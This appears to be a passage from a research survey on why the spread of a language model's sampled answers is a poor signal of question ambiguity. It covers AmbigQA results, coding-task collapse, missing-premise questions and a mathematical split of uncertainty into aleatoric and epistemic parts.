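| Semantic entropy | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Number of answer clusters | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Final-layer representation | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Middle-layer representation | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

On AmbigQA, none of the six uncertainty measures exceeded an AUROC of 0.55. Internal representations did much better, although they had the advantage of a classifier trained on labelled questions. Spread was not a useful sign of ambiguity even for A²Search-7B, a model trained specifically to recognise ambiguous questions. Its number of answer clusters had an AUROC of 0.485, compared with 0.707 for its final-layer representation.

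The advantage of the internal representations largely disappeared on the other two datasets, whose labels are less suited to the test. A language model, rather than people, labelled the TriviaQA quiz questions. The last column covers yes/no questions on which the evidence conflicts, such as "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?", but these questions can still be clear. That dataset also has only 100 validation questions, so the differences there could easily be due to chance.

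Spread was a weak signal in other experiments too. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, gave three models a Wikipedia passage with each AmbigQA question and found AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.56 for semantic entropy. On medical questions, *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.62. Nahum and colleagues detected ambiguity on AmbigQA about as well by sampling readings of each question without answering them. The largest model Chen and colleagues tested has 27 billion parameters, so these results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

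A classifier that reads internal representations can also score well without detecting ambiguity. Staliūnaitė and colleagues raise this concern about *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which compared original questions with versions rewritten to remove the ambiguity. Rewriting changes the wording in systematic ways, so a classifier could learn only to recognise rewritten questions. The signal was strongest in the early layers, which mostly process individual words, and this is consistent with the concern. The AmbigQA test above avoids the problem by comparing different original questions. *Mind the Ambiguity* reports near-perfect AUROCs for its own trained classifier, which should be checked for the same problem.

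### When a confident answer counts as an error

AmbigQA is arguably an unfair test because its ambiguities are subtle. Goloburda and colleagues used more obvious ones in a set of 539 question triplets. Each triplet has a clear question with one answer, a question with several correct answers, and a question missing a crucial detail. In one example, a question about the first club to win the European Cup, the Cup Winners' Cup and the UEFA Cup becomes a question about the first club to win "all three of those tournaments". GPT-5 drafted the questions, and people checked and often rewrote them.

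They tested 16 uncertainty methods on five models, including GPT-4.1, and scored each method by its prediction-rejection ratio. To compute it, one discards a model's answers in order, starting with the most uncertain, and tracks the accuracy of those that remain. The ratio compares the area *A* under this accuracy curve with the areas for random and perfect orderings:

$$PRR = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

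A ratio of 0 means the ordering is no better than discarding answers at random, and 1 means that every wrong answer is discarded before any right one. Suppose a model gives four answers which, from most to least uncertain, are wrong, right, wrong and right. The accuracy of the remaining answers is 50% with none discarded, 66.7% with one discarded, 50% with two and 100% with three, an average of 66.7%. A perfect ordering would average 79.2% and a random one 50%, so the ratio is 16.7/29.2, or about 0.57. This example stops after discarding 75% of the answers, as Goloburda and colleagues did.

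A response to an ambiguous question counted as correct only if the model asked for clarification, pointed out the ambiguity or declined to answer. Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.5% of these questions, Qwen-2.5-14B for 0.7%, and the other three models never did. The prompt probably contributed, because it told the models to "provide only the answer". Almost every response to an ambiguous question therefore counted as an error, so a good uncertainty score should have ranked these questions among the most uncertain.

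No method identified ambiguous factual questions well. Averaged over the five models, the ratio for semantic entropy fell from 0.589 on clear single-answer questions to 0.444 when ambiguous questions were added. The ratio for the best method on the clear questions fell from 0.644 to 0.427. Ambiguous questions received lower uncertainty scores than clear questions that the model answered wrongly, because the models often answered only one interpretation, and did so consistently. For Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-14B, asking the model how likely its answer was to be correct worked best on the mixed set.

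The missing details in these questions are obvious to any reader, so disagreement among annotators can't explain the result. However, Goloburda and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which might detect the missing details before answering.

A model that confidently answers one reading of an ambiguous question is counted as right under the scoring rule of Cole and colleagues and wrong under that of Goloburda and colleagues. Neither rule checks whether the model chose the reading the person meant.

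### Using ambiguity to predict errors

Spread is a poor indicator of ambiguity, but knowing that a question is ambiguous can help in interpreting its spread. Staliūnaitė and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was right under any reading of the question. They found that semantic entropy predicted Qwen3-14B's errors much better on AmbigQA's clear questions (a prediction-rejection ratio of 0.54) than on its ambiguous ones (0.30).

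One approach trains two small networks to predict errors from uncertainty scores, one for clear questions and one for ambiguous questions. A separate classifier estimates the probability that a question is ambiguous, and that probability determines the weight each network receives. With this method, the ratio for semantic entropy on Qwen3-14B rose from 0.42 to 0.51 on AmbigQA and from 0.64 to 0.76 on TriviaQA.

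The gain was much smaller when the networks used all six uncertainty measures. On AmbigQA the ratio rose from 0.555 to 0.571 for Qwen3-14B, and only from 0.632 to 0.633 for Llama-3.1-8B. Staliūnaitė and colleagues chose their training settings using the same AmbigQA and TriviaQA questions they reported results on, so the figures may be somewhat inflated.

One example is the question "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" The game has 256 levels, but the difficulty stops rising after 21, and both numbers count as valid answers. A predictor that used only semantic entropy estimated a 74% chance of an error. A version that also used the ambiguity estimate put the chance near zero. The ambiguity estimate was far from decisive, at 0.53 for this question and 0.44 for a clear question about the number of lines in a sonnet.

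### A detector trained on lists of answers

The most encouraging result for sampled answers comes from Shi, Castellucci and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models*. Unlike a plain entropy threshold, their method gives the model a passage that contains the relevant facts and asks it to list every plausible answer instead of choosing one. They then count how often each answer appears across ten samples.

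They then compute the entropy three times: over all the answers, over those that appear more than once, and over those that appear more than twice. Dropping rare answers should remove many mistakes, which raise the entropy and make a clear question look ambiguous. For example, when they asked who sang "Climb Every Mountain" in the film *The Sound of Music*, the model's answers included Rodgers and Hammerstein, who wrote the song.

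Finally, Shi and colleagues compare each entropy with several thresholds and pass the results to a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. The forest needs only six labelled examples, which they reshuffle into hundreds of training prompts.

The table shows the accuracy of each method with Llama-2-70B. The last column gives the accuracy of always choosing the more common label, as implied by the precision, recall and accuracy that Shi and colleagues report.

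| Dataset | Random forest | Entropy threshold | Repetition | Always the same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA (AmbigQA questions with passages) | 64.6% | 61.6% | 51.6% | about 57% |
| PACIFIC (financial tables and text) | 61.6% | 59.9% | 54.6% | about 63% |
| Abg-CoQA (conversations about a passage) | 70.8% | 62.0% | 51.6% | about 52% |

The forest beat the entropy threshold on all three datasets, and on Abg-CoQA it did substantially better than guessing. On PACIFIC, however, calling every question clear would have done slightly better than the forest. On ASQA, the forest wrongly flagged more than half of the clear questions as ambiguous, and these false alarms made up 25% of the whole set.

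Accuracy also depends on the supplied passages. When Shi and colleagues replaced them with the top three results from a search system, accuracy on ASQA fell to 58.6%, close to the score for calling every question ambiguous. This figure is probably the better guide to practical performance, because a real system would usually have to find its own passages.

Lee and colleagues later tested the method of Shi and colleagues with Qwen2.5-14B on a broader benchmark that includes garbled searches and requests for advice. They report F1 for each class, which combines the share of questions assigned to the class that belong there with the share of the class that the method finds. The method scored about 45 out of 100 on both ambiguous and clear questions. A plain entropy threshold scored 65 on ambiguous questions and 1 on clear ones, almost exactly the same as calling every question ambiguous. The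 benchmark uses the stricter definition of ambiguity, under which valid answers must conflict, which puts methods that respond to any variety in the answers at a disadvantage.

### Sampling across small changes in wording

Chen and colleagues sampled answers to slightly different versions of each question and measured the spread of all the answers together. To make the versions, they replaced words with synonyms or added an opening such as "Hey so". They reasoned that small changes might shift the model from one reading of an ambiguous question to another, but should not change its answer to a clear question. They used fixed rules to make the changes because a language model asked to paraphrase an ambiguous question may remove the ambiguity.

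This helped more on some datasets than on others. On Abg-CoQA, it raised the AUROC from 0.49–0.56 with semantic entropy to 0.62–0.65. On AmbigQA with passages, it raised the AUROC from 0.49 to 0.63 for Qwen3-4B but lowered it for the other two models. Chen and colleagues suggest that a long passage can keep the model to one interpretation of a question, however the question is worded.

The method did best on questions about photographs, with an AUROC of 0.79 for Gemma-3-27B. At the threshold Chen and colleagues chose, it flagged 376 of 540 ambiguous questions and wrongly flagged 46 of 180 clear ones. Of the 164 ambiguous questions it missed, 154 had an unclear reference, such as a "that" which could refer to several objects. For 69 of those 154, the model gave at most two distinct answers across all the versions. Nearly half of the false alarms were counting questions, on which the model's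 answers probably varied because it had trouble counting the objects.

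## Why models often agree on an unclear question

The spread of sampled answers can't reveal an unclear question if every sample interprets the question the same way. The answers then agree, just as they would for a clear question that the model can answer, and the result is a false negative. Programming tasks are good for studying this problem because researchers can compare the answers by running them.

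### Programs written from unclear instructions

Richter and Papadakis ran the most direct test in July 2026. They used three coding benchmarks and versions of their tasks that researchers had deliberately made unclear. Each of the 378 short Python exercises in MBPP had three such versions: one with ambiguous wording, one with a missing requirement, and one with contradictory requirements. HumanEval (164 tasks) and LiveCodeBench (182 competition-style problems) had one underspecified version each.

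Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B wrote up to 25 programs per task at a temperature of 0.8. Two programs went into the same cluster if they gave the same output on every test input in the benchmark.

One example comes from the original MBPP, so nobody made it unclear on purpose. The task is to write a function that returns the maximum value in a list of mixed types. The list might contain 3, 5, 7.5 and "pear" (an invented example).

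| Reading of "maximum value" | Result |
|---|---|
| Largest number of any kind | 7.5 |
| Largest integer | 5 |
| Last string in alphabetical order | "pear" |

Every program sampled from Claude Sonnet 4.5 picks the largest number, but the benchmark's tests require the largest integer. The programs therefore all fall into one cluster and the entropy is zero, even though they are all wrong. Nothing in the samples suggests that the task has other readings.

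A weak set of tests can also make a model seem more consistent than it is. If the list were 3, 7, 2.5 and "pear", the largest number and the largest integer would both be 7, so programs based on the two readings would give the same output. When Richter and Papadakis replaced the benchmark's tests with 1,000 inputs generated by a language model, Claude's rate of agreement on a wrong program rose slightly on most of the unclear benchmarks, although it fell by about half on LiveCodeBench.

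On average, unclear wording increased the spread. The measure of spread, inconsistency, is the chance that two random programs for the same task behave differently on a random test input. It rose 2.79-fold, though this figure seems to be for Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone. But many unclear tasks had no spread at all. The table gives the share of unclear tasks for which all ten samples behaved identically.

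| Unclear tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 59.8% | 50.3% | 73.0% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 66.1% | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 64.6% | 57.1% | 57.4% |
| HumanEval, underspecified | 86.6% | 76.2% | 89.6% |
| LiveCodeBench, underspecified | 50.0% | 53.3% | 44.5% |

A detector that looked for more than one cluster would have missed at least half of the unclear MBPP tasks, whichever model and type of fault one picks. With 25 samples it would still have missed between 23.8% and 61.6%. Even contradictory instructions, which no program can fully satisfy, usually led to a single behaviour. (The Qwen3-32B figures need some caution. Its pass rates on the incomplete tasks match those of GPT-4.1-mini to the decimal at all four sample sizes, which suggests a copying error.)

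Agreement is harmless if the model has settled on what the person wanted. Richter and Papadakis therefore separately counted the tasks on which all the programs behaved alike but failed the original tests. They call this detrimental collapse. Its rate on the unclear MBPP tasks was between 23% and 55%, depending on the model and the type of fault. The results for GPT-4.1-mini can be compared with those for the original wording. In the table below, the third column is the second column divided by the corresponding figure in the previous table.

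| Tasks | Agreed on a wrong program | Share of agreements that were wrong | Agreed on a wrong program, original wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 23.0% | 46% | 11.1% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 32.3% | 58% | 11.1% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 49.7% | 87% | 11.1% |
| HumanEval, underspecified | 11.0% | 14% | 3.0% |
| LiveCodeBench, underspecified | 31.9% | 60% | 32.4% |

The HumanEval tasks include sample inputs and outputs, which partly make up for the unclear text, so most agreements there were on the right program. On LiveCodeBench, the rate was about the same before and after the rewriting. Task difficulty is the more likely cause there, since models can also agree on a wrong answer to a clear question. MBPP gives the best evidence that unclear wording itself leads to confident mistakes.

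"Wrong" here means different from what the task's original author intended. A careful programmer might also guess differently from the author once someone has removed a requirement from the text. The models may therefore have chosen reasonable readings, but their agreement gave no sign that other readings were possible.

More samples and higher temperatures help somewhat. On the original MBPP tasks, GPT-4.1-mini's samples agreed on a wrong program in 19.6% of cases with five samples and 8.5% with 25. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 reduced the rate from 15.1% to 10.3%. Sampling is cheap for one question, but ten samples for each MBPP task cost about $13 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the 300 per task needed to rule out other behaviours with a probability of 1% or more would cost about $391. Coding tools that ask for clarification only when their sampled programs disagree would not ask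 about any task where the samples agree on a wrong program.

Similar results come from database queries. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, used requests such as "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", in which the budget may apply to both genres or only to thrillers. They sampled ten answers from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, for each of 131 ambiguous requests. The ten samples for a request never included a correct query for every reading, and ten samples covered no more readings than five samples did.

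That zero probably overstates the collapse, because a small model may adopt a second reading but write a faulty query for it, and the sampling settings removed unlikely tokens. However, after Saparina and Lapata trained the same model to list the possible readings with a query for each, it covered every reading for 74% of the requests. Without that training, instructing the model to make such a list raised the figure to only 3.8%.

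### Ambiguous number sequences

An early study of the problem, *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2023), used number sequences, for which one can list all the permitted answers. It gave OpenAI models the start of a sequence and a list of the kinds of rule that could have produced it. For example, 7, 11, 15 could continue with 19 if each term is 4*x* + 3 for successive whole numbers *x*. It could also continue with another 15 if the rule is to write 6, 9, 12 and 15 in binary and set the last two digits of each to 1.

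Bartsch and colleagues asked models for the next number in a sequence in one conversation and for the rule in another, then checked whether the two answers matched. For example, a model that said 19 in the first conversation should have given 4*x* + 3 in the second. Consistency rose with capability across the three models, with answers matching 67% of the time for text-davinci-003, 75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 82% for GPT-4. Bartsch and colleagues calculate that choosing at random among the valid answers would have produced rates between 9% and 15%.

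Bartsch and colleagues used a temperature of 0, so they compared the model's preferred answers to two related questions and did not measure the spread of many answers to one. High consistency suggests that the model favours the same reading of the sequence whichever question it is asked, but it doesn't show how often sampling would produce a different reading.

They could examine this more closely for text-davinci-003, the only model whose token probabilities were available. They tested whether it gave the other valid continuations a higher probability than any invalid number, and it usually did. When it had to choose a rule instead of a number, it passed at most 30% of the time. They conclude that even a highly consistent model computes several possible answers and places "significant weight" on the alternatives.

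That weight is large only compared with the weight on invalid numbers. The median log probability was about −13.8 (roughly one in a million) for a valid continuation that the model did not choose, and −20.7 (one in a billion) for an invalid number. The model clearly distinguished valid alternatives from mistakes, but at the median probability, ten thousand samples would almost certainly not include the alternative. So a model can have information about a second reading that never shows up as spread in its sampled answers.

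In one version of the experiment, the prompt told the model to choose randomly if several rules fitted the sequence. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 still answered about as consistently as when the prompt asked for matching answers.

### What might cause the collapse

Richter and Papadakis leave the causes open. A single reading may dominate the training data, post-training may narrow a model's outputs, or models may be poor at producing varied answers in the right proportions. Experiments support the last two explanations, but those experiments used random processes rather than unclear questions. The evidence about training data is mostly anecdotal.

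**Training data.** If nearly every web page that mentions the ten-dollar bill means the American one, a model trained on those pages should adopt that reading. Testing this plausible explanation would require comparing how often each reading of a question occurs in the training data with how often it occurs in the model's samples. The closest thing to such a test is a single case in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on the model of that name. A question in Russian about how long crows incubate their eggs overlapped in wording with an ambiguous training example, and the model answered with the number of eggs. With one worked example in the prompt it gave the breeding season, and with two it gave the incubation time. The overlap may have influenced the first answer, but the case mainly shows that examples in a prompt can change which reading a model adopts.

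Developers first train a base model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. This second stage is called post-training. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) argues, on conceptual grounds rather than from measurements, that post-training favours a single confident interpretation because it penalises hedging.

*UNPREDICTABENCH* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models produce random values from specified distributions, and compared three small base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The paper reports that tuning usually reduced variety. Its scores suggest that tuning also reduced accuracy, although the paper describes a slight improvement. Llama-3.2-1B matched the target distribution on 11.3% of the problems before tuning and 2.8% after it, and the other two models seem to have lost about one and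 three percentage points. However, the tuned models less often gave values that the distribution doesn't allow.

This is direct evidence that post-training can narrow a model's outputs, although it comes from only three models, each with at most about 3 billion parameters. A better test of the explanation would be to sample answers to the same unclear questions from a base model and its post-trained version, then count the different interpretations in each set of answers.

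Even if a model would rate two readings as 70% and 30% likely, its sampled answers might not follow those proportions. In their main experiment, Abaskohi and colleagues tested this kind of sampling with 448 problems, such as drawing a number from a named distribution, predicting the output of a program that uses random numbers, or shuffling a short list. They asked each model every question 100 times at a temperature of 1 and compared the answers with 10,000 draws from the correct distribution.

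The comparison uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative shares of the two sets. With these sample sizes and the chosen threshold, a model fails only if that gap exceeds about 22 percentage points. For a fair coin, a model would have to give the same side at least 73 times in 100 to fail.

Most models failed even this lenient test on most problems. Nemotron-3 Super, the best of them, passed on 32.6% of the problems, GPT-5.4 on 15.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 4.7%, while an ordinary random number generator passed on every problem. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed every shuffling problem.

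The agreement doesn't seem to come from the software that draws the tokens. Abaskohi and colleagues examined Llama-3.2-1B's probabilities on two of the problems and found them concentrated in the same places as the samples. Temperature made a large difference, though. Nemotron-3 Super passed about 40% of the text and code problems at a temperature of 1.2 and 5% at 0.1.

Letting models reason before answering only slightly improved the final scores of most models tested. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's reasoning contained much more variety than its answers. Judged on 20 values at a time, its final answers passed on 17% of problems, because it tended to give the same number, while the numbers mentioned in its reasoning passed on 47%. A model's reasoning may therefore include several possibilities even when its answer is the same every time. For Nemotron-3 Super, however, the numbers in the reasoning matched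 the target distributions much less often than the answers did.

These results show that one can't read a model's sample counts as its estimates of how likely each possibility is. They are less informative about why a model adopts one reading of an unclear question, because a request for a random number calls for variety, while someone who asks about a ten-dollar bill wants the most useful answer.

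### When agreement is reasonable

A model may be right to adopt the same reading of an unclear question every time. Suppose 95% of the people who ask a question intend one reading and 5% intend another. A model that always adopts the more common reading satisfies 95% of them, while one that adopts each reading as often as people intend it satisfies 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%. Always choosing the more common reading is better even when the split is 60 to 40, by 60% to 52%.

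If a model can give only one answer and can't ask a question, its best policy is to choose the most likely reading every time, which removes all the spread. Training that rewards a model for satisfying as many people as possible could therefore remove the spread even where the second reading is common, making spread a less reliable way to detect ambiguity. For the person asking, it matters whether the model mentions the other reading or asks about it when a wrong guess would have serious consequences.

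People often guess as well. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examined conversations between people working on a task and found that they rarely asked about an ambiguous reference. They preferred "to act presumptively", although unresolved ambiguities sometimes required clarification later. Language models sometimes did ask in the same situations.

A model may also have no second answer to give. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) proposes distinguishing the correct answers that exist from those a particular model can produce. If a question about a sports record could refer to two players and the model has information about only one, the question is ambiguous, but the model has no alternative it can meaningfully act on. On this view, we shouldn't expect its samples to vary. The distinction explains why sampling misses the ambiguity, but a person who meant the other player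 still gets the wrong answer.

The coding results give a rough idea of how often agreement is justified. When all ten programs from GPT-4.1-mini behaved alike, they did what the original author wanted in 86% of cases on HumanEval, 54% on the ambiguous MBPP tasks and 13% on the contradictory ones. The HumanEval figure supports the view that agreement is justified, but on the ambiguous MBPP tasks the agreed answer was wrong almost half the time. These tasks were made unclear on purpose, and the most likely reading may be right more often in ordinary requests.

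### Missing information and false premises

Collapse can also happen when a question leaves out a fact. In the dog prescription example, a model might assume the same weight in every sample or a different one each time. Most studies of such questions, including all of those below, can't distinguish these cases because they record whether the model declined, asked for clarification or pointed out the problem, but don't measure how much its answers vary. They show how often models answer questions they should query, which is a precondition for collapse, but not how often all the samples make the same assumption.

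Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. They counted a response as an abstention if it declined to answer, expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was wrong with the question. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Results ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a set of medical questions. Among other difficulties, models consistently struggled with questions that had missing information or false premises.

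Researchers created mathematics problems with missing information by deleting everything before the final question. A problem about cars arriving at a car park, for example, would be reduced to asking how many cars are there. Two models trained to reason step by step abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, and they often invented the missing facts. When one of them, s1.1, was allowed to reason for longer, it became more accurate on answerable problems but abstained just as often or less.

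The models' reasoning often included doubts that their final answers left out. A researcher who compared only the final answers would miss this evidence that a model had detected a problem. A system prompt that described when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, so part of the difficulty is that models can detect a problem with a question and still answer it.

Kirichenko and colleagues also followed the Tülu 3 family of models through post-training. Training on example responses and human preferences tended to increase abstention on most kinds of question, but abstention on questions with missing context dropped sharply during the first stage. A later stage, which rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems, reduced abstention further. They suggest that rewarding only definite answers teaches a model to give one whether or not the question allows it.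 These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) found that reasoning models wrote two to four times as much on problems with a missing premise as on well-defined ones. They often identified the missing premise early, but then kept rereading the question and guessing what the user meant. Models without reasoning training wrote less and identified the missing premise sooner. The extra reasoning was therefore mostly wasted, and it could have led the samples to different guesses or to the same one.

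More recent work suggests that training can reduce the problem. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on questions with missing premises. On difficult but answerable mathematics problems, the models then gave shorter and less hesitant responses than before, and solved slightly more of the problems within eight attempts. So teaching a model to recognise missing information need not make it worse at answerable problems.

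Newer benchmarks also reward responses that are more useful than a refusal. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) has 274 faulty problems and gives credit for asking, answering conditionally or abstaining. Several models did relatively well when a number was missing, but had more trouble with an altered qualifier or a shortened condition. A problem with a weakened condition can still look complete, without the obvious hole that a missing number leaves in a calculation. *MIRA-Math* (2026) requires a model to request the exact missing value in its own words and then use the reply to solve the problem.

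*Knowing but Not Showing* finds that models are even less likely to ask for clarification of an ambiguous question when they are given retrieved text, apparently because the text makes it easier to give an answer.

### Research agents that fill the gaps themselves

A deep research agent is a language model that searches for sources over many steps and writes a long report with citations, so a wrong assumption at the start can waste a lot of work. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied what these agents do with incomplete requests.

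Wen and colleagues began with three junior researchers who used such an agent for two weeks and rewrote their questions when the reports disappointed them. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information that the first lacked. This was usually a precise technical term, a preference about the answer, or the scope of the question, such as a period or population. They then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing benchmarks and gave the altered questions to three agents.

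The table shows the responses on one benchmark, ResearchQA, after they had removed all three kinds of information.

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness of a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

The agents' scores for meeting the original request fell by 60% to 65%. The share of citations that supported their claims did not change significantly in the tests that measured it. A reader who checked the references would therefore find little sign that the report had answered a different question.

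One question was about using inhaled tranexamic acid to stop bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When Wen and colleagues removed the mention of the operation, DR Tulu-8B wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The shortened question was still reasonable, and the agent could not have known about the tonsillectomy, so some of the drop reflects the missing information rather than a failure to notice that the request was incomplete. When they removed "moderate-to-severe" from a question about treating eczema, the agent still got full marks because its report covered severe cases.

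Stating an assumption didn't reliably help. In three of the four conditions, agents that did so lost more marks than those that showed no awareness of a gap, perhaps because they noticed mainly the gaps that were hardest to fill. The agents also took fewer search terms from the user's question, and more of their terms came from neither the question nor any document they had found. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents were relying more on what they had learned in training. This fits the idea that training supplies a default reading, but the evidence is indirect, since a shorter question gives an agent fewer of the user's words to search for.

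## Why a wide spread need not mean ambiguity

A model may adopt the same reading of an unclear question every time, so a narrow spread doesn't prove that a question is clear. A clear question can also produce a wide spread. Suppose someone asks a model each of these questions twenty times (the counts are invented).

| Question | Answers | Reason for the split | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Georgia? | 10 Tbilisi, 10 Atlanta | Two readings | Ask which Georgia |
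| Name one princess in the film *Frozen*. | 10 Elsa, 10 Anna | Two correct answers | Give either name |
| Which protein does the drug sotorasib target? | 10 KRAS G12C, 10 KRAS G12D | The model is guessing | Look it up |

Only the first question is ambiguous, but all three have the same histogram, with an entropy of 0.69 nats and a variation ratio of 0.5. Any threshold that flags the question about Georgia will also flag the other two.

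### Knowing more answers widens the spread

Suppose a question has *N* equally good answers, and a model knows all of them and has no preference. It gives each answer with probability 1/*N*, so the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{N}\ln\frac{1}{N} = \ln N$$

When a model spreads its samples evenly over several correct answers, their entropy is 0.69 nats for two answers, 1.79 for six and 3.0 for twenty. A model that has learned only one of six correct answers and always gives it has an entropy of 0, so the model that has learned more answers looks less certain by this measure. A detector based on entropy would also rate a request to name a desert animal, which has many correct answers, as far more ambiguous than a question with two equally likely readings.

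Goloburda and colleagues found that variety among correct answers raises uncertainty scores. In *MAQA*, Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024) directly observed probability spreading across options in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. As the number of correct answers grew, the highest probability the models gave to any one option fell, but the total for the top five options stayed about the same.

*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with 12,000 factual questions that had one, two, four or six correct answers. The researchers kept the difficulty similar by using the same templates throughout, such as a request to name one person who received a certain award between two dates, where a wider range of dates adds correct answers. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-70B, with both confidence scores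 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Number of correct answers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0% | 55.4% | 59.9% | 61.7% |
| Confidence from agreement between samples | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| Confidence from semantic entropy | 60.8 | 57.9 | 49.7 | 45.2 |

The model was right more often as the number of correct answers grew, but both scores fell. Confidence from agreement was 15.4 points lower on questions with six correct answers than on questions with one for the 70-billion-parameter model, but only 5.6 points lower for the 8-billion-parameter model. This is probably because the larger model knows more of the correct answers and alternates among them.

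Two questions about headache drugs illustrate the problem. When asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol, a model answers "acetaminophen" in 18 of 20 samples, which gives a confidence of 0.9. When asked for an over-the-counter headache drug, it again answers correctly 18 times, but 6 samples name acetaminophen and 12 name ibuprofen. Its confidence in acetaminophen is now only 0.3, although that answer is just as good.

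Their remedy is to add up the probabilities of the sampled answers instead of scoring only one. This improved the confidence scores on mixed sets of questions. In principle, though, a model that splits its samples between two wrong names could also get a high total.

### Splitting uncertainty into two parts

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, a paper they revised in January 2026, explain mathematically why spread works for some questions and fails for others. They compare two distributions over answer clusters. One is the model's distribution, *p*. The other is the true distribution, *p\**, which specifies how often an ideal model would give each correct answer. They then split the model's total uncertainty into two parts:

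$$-\sum_i p^*_i \ln p_i \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_i p^*_i \ln p^*_i}_{H(p^*)} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_i p^*_i \ln \frac{p^*_i}{p_i}}_{KL(p^* \,\|\, p)}$$

The first part, *H(p\*)*, is the entropy of the true distribution. It is 0 when there is one correct answer and grows when there are more. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one and is 0 when they match. Tomov and colleagues call the first part aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. Only epistemic uncertainty is a reason for a user not to trust the model.

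An even split between Elsa and Anna has a total uncertainty of 0.69 nats, all of it in the first part if both answers are equally good. An even split on the sotorasib question has the same total, but all of it is in the second part because only KRAS G12C is correct.

Tomov and colleagues use the word "ambiguity" for the first part, but they limit it to variation that no clarification could remove, so they mainly study clear questions with several correct answers, not questions with several readings. The boundary can be hard to draw. One of their examples asks which medication to take for type 2 diabetes, and metformin and several other drugs are plausible answers. A doctor would probably ask about the patient before choosing, so clarification could remove some of that variation.

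### Why entropy works when there is one right answer

When a question has only one correct answer, the first part of the total is 0 and the second reduces to −ln *p*(correct answer), so the model's error depends only on the probability it gives to that answer.

High entropy guarantees a substantial error in this case because it limits the probability of every answer, including the correct one. For example, if the entropy is 0.90 nats and there are three possible answers, no answer can have a probability above about 64%. The error must then be at least 0.44 nats, whichever answer is correct.

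Low entropy offers a weaker assurance, because the answer with nearly all the probability could be wrong. Tomov and colleagues show that these confident mistakes must be uncommon if the model's average error is small. If a confident mistake is one where the correct answer has a probability below 1%, each adds at least 4.6 nats (ln 100) of error. A model with an average error of 0.5 nats can therefore make one on at most 11% of questions. This limit is of little use for questions chosen because models get them wrong, such as a collection of common misconceptions.

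High entropy therefore means a large error, and low entropy usually means a small one. This explains why semantic entropy does well on trivia questions with one correct answer.

### Why no score based on the histogram can separate them

The guarantee no longer holds when a question may have several correct answers. Tomov and colleagues prove that the model's error cannot be calculated from its distribution alone. Their proof takes any distribution *p* over *K* possible answers and considers two possible truths.

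1. The true distribution is exactly *p*. The divergence is then 0, so the model makes no error.
2. The only correct answer is the one to which the model gives the least probability, *p*<sub>min</sub>. The divergence is then −ln *p*<sub>min</sub>. Since the *K* probabilities add up to 1, the smallest is at most 1/*K*, so the error is at least ln *K*.

The model's distribution is the same in both cases, so any score calculated from it is the same too. For instance, a model might give three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Its error is 0 if those are the right proportions and 2.3 nats if only the third answer is correct, but the entropy is 0.90 nats either way.

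The result applies to the variation ratio, the number of clusters and any more elaborate formula. Taking more samples doesn't help, because the result holds even when we know *p* exactly. The same reasoning applies to readings, since the questions about Georgia and sotorasib can produce identical distributions.

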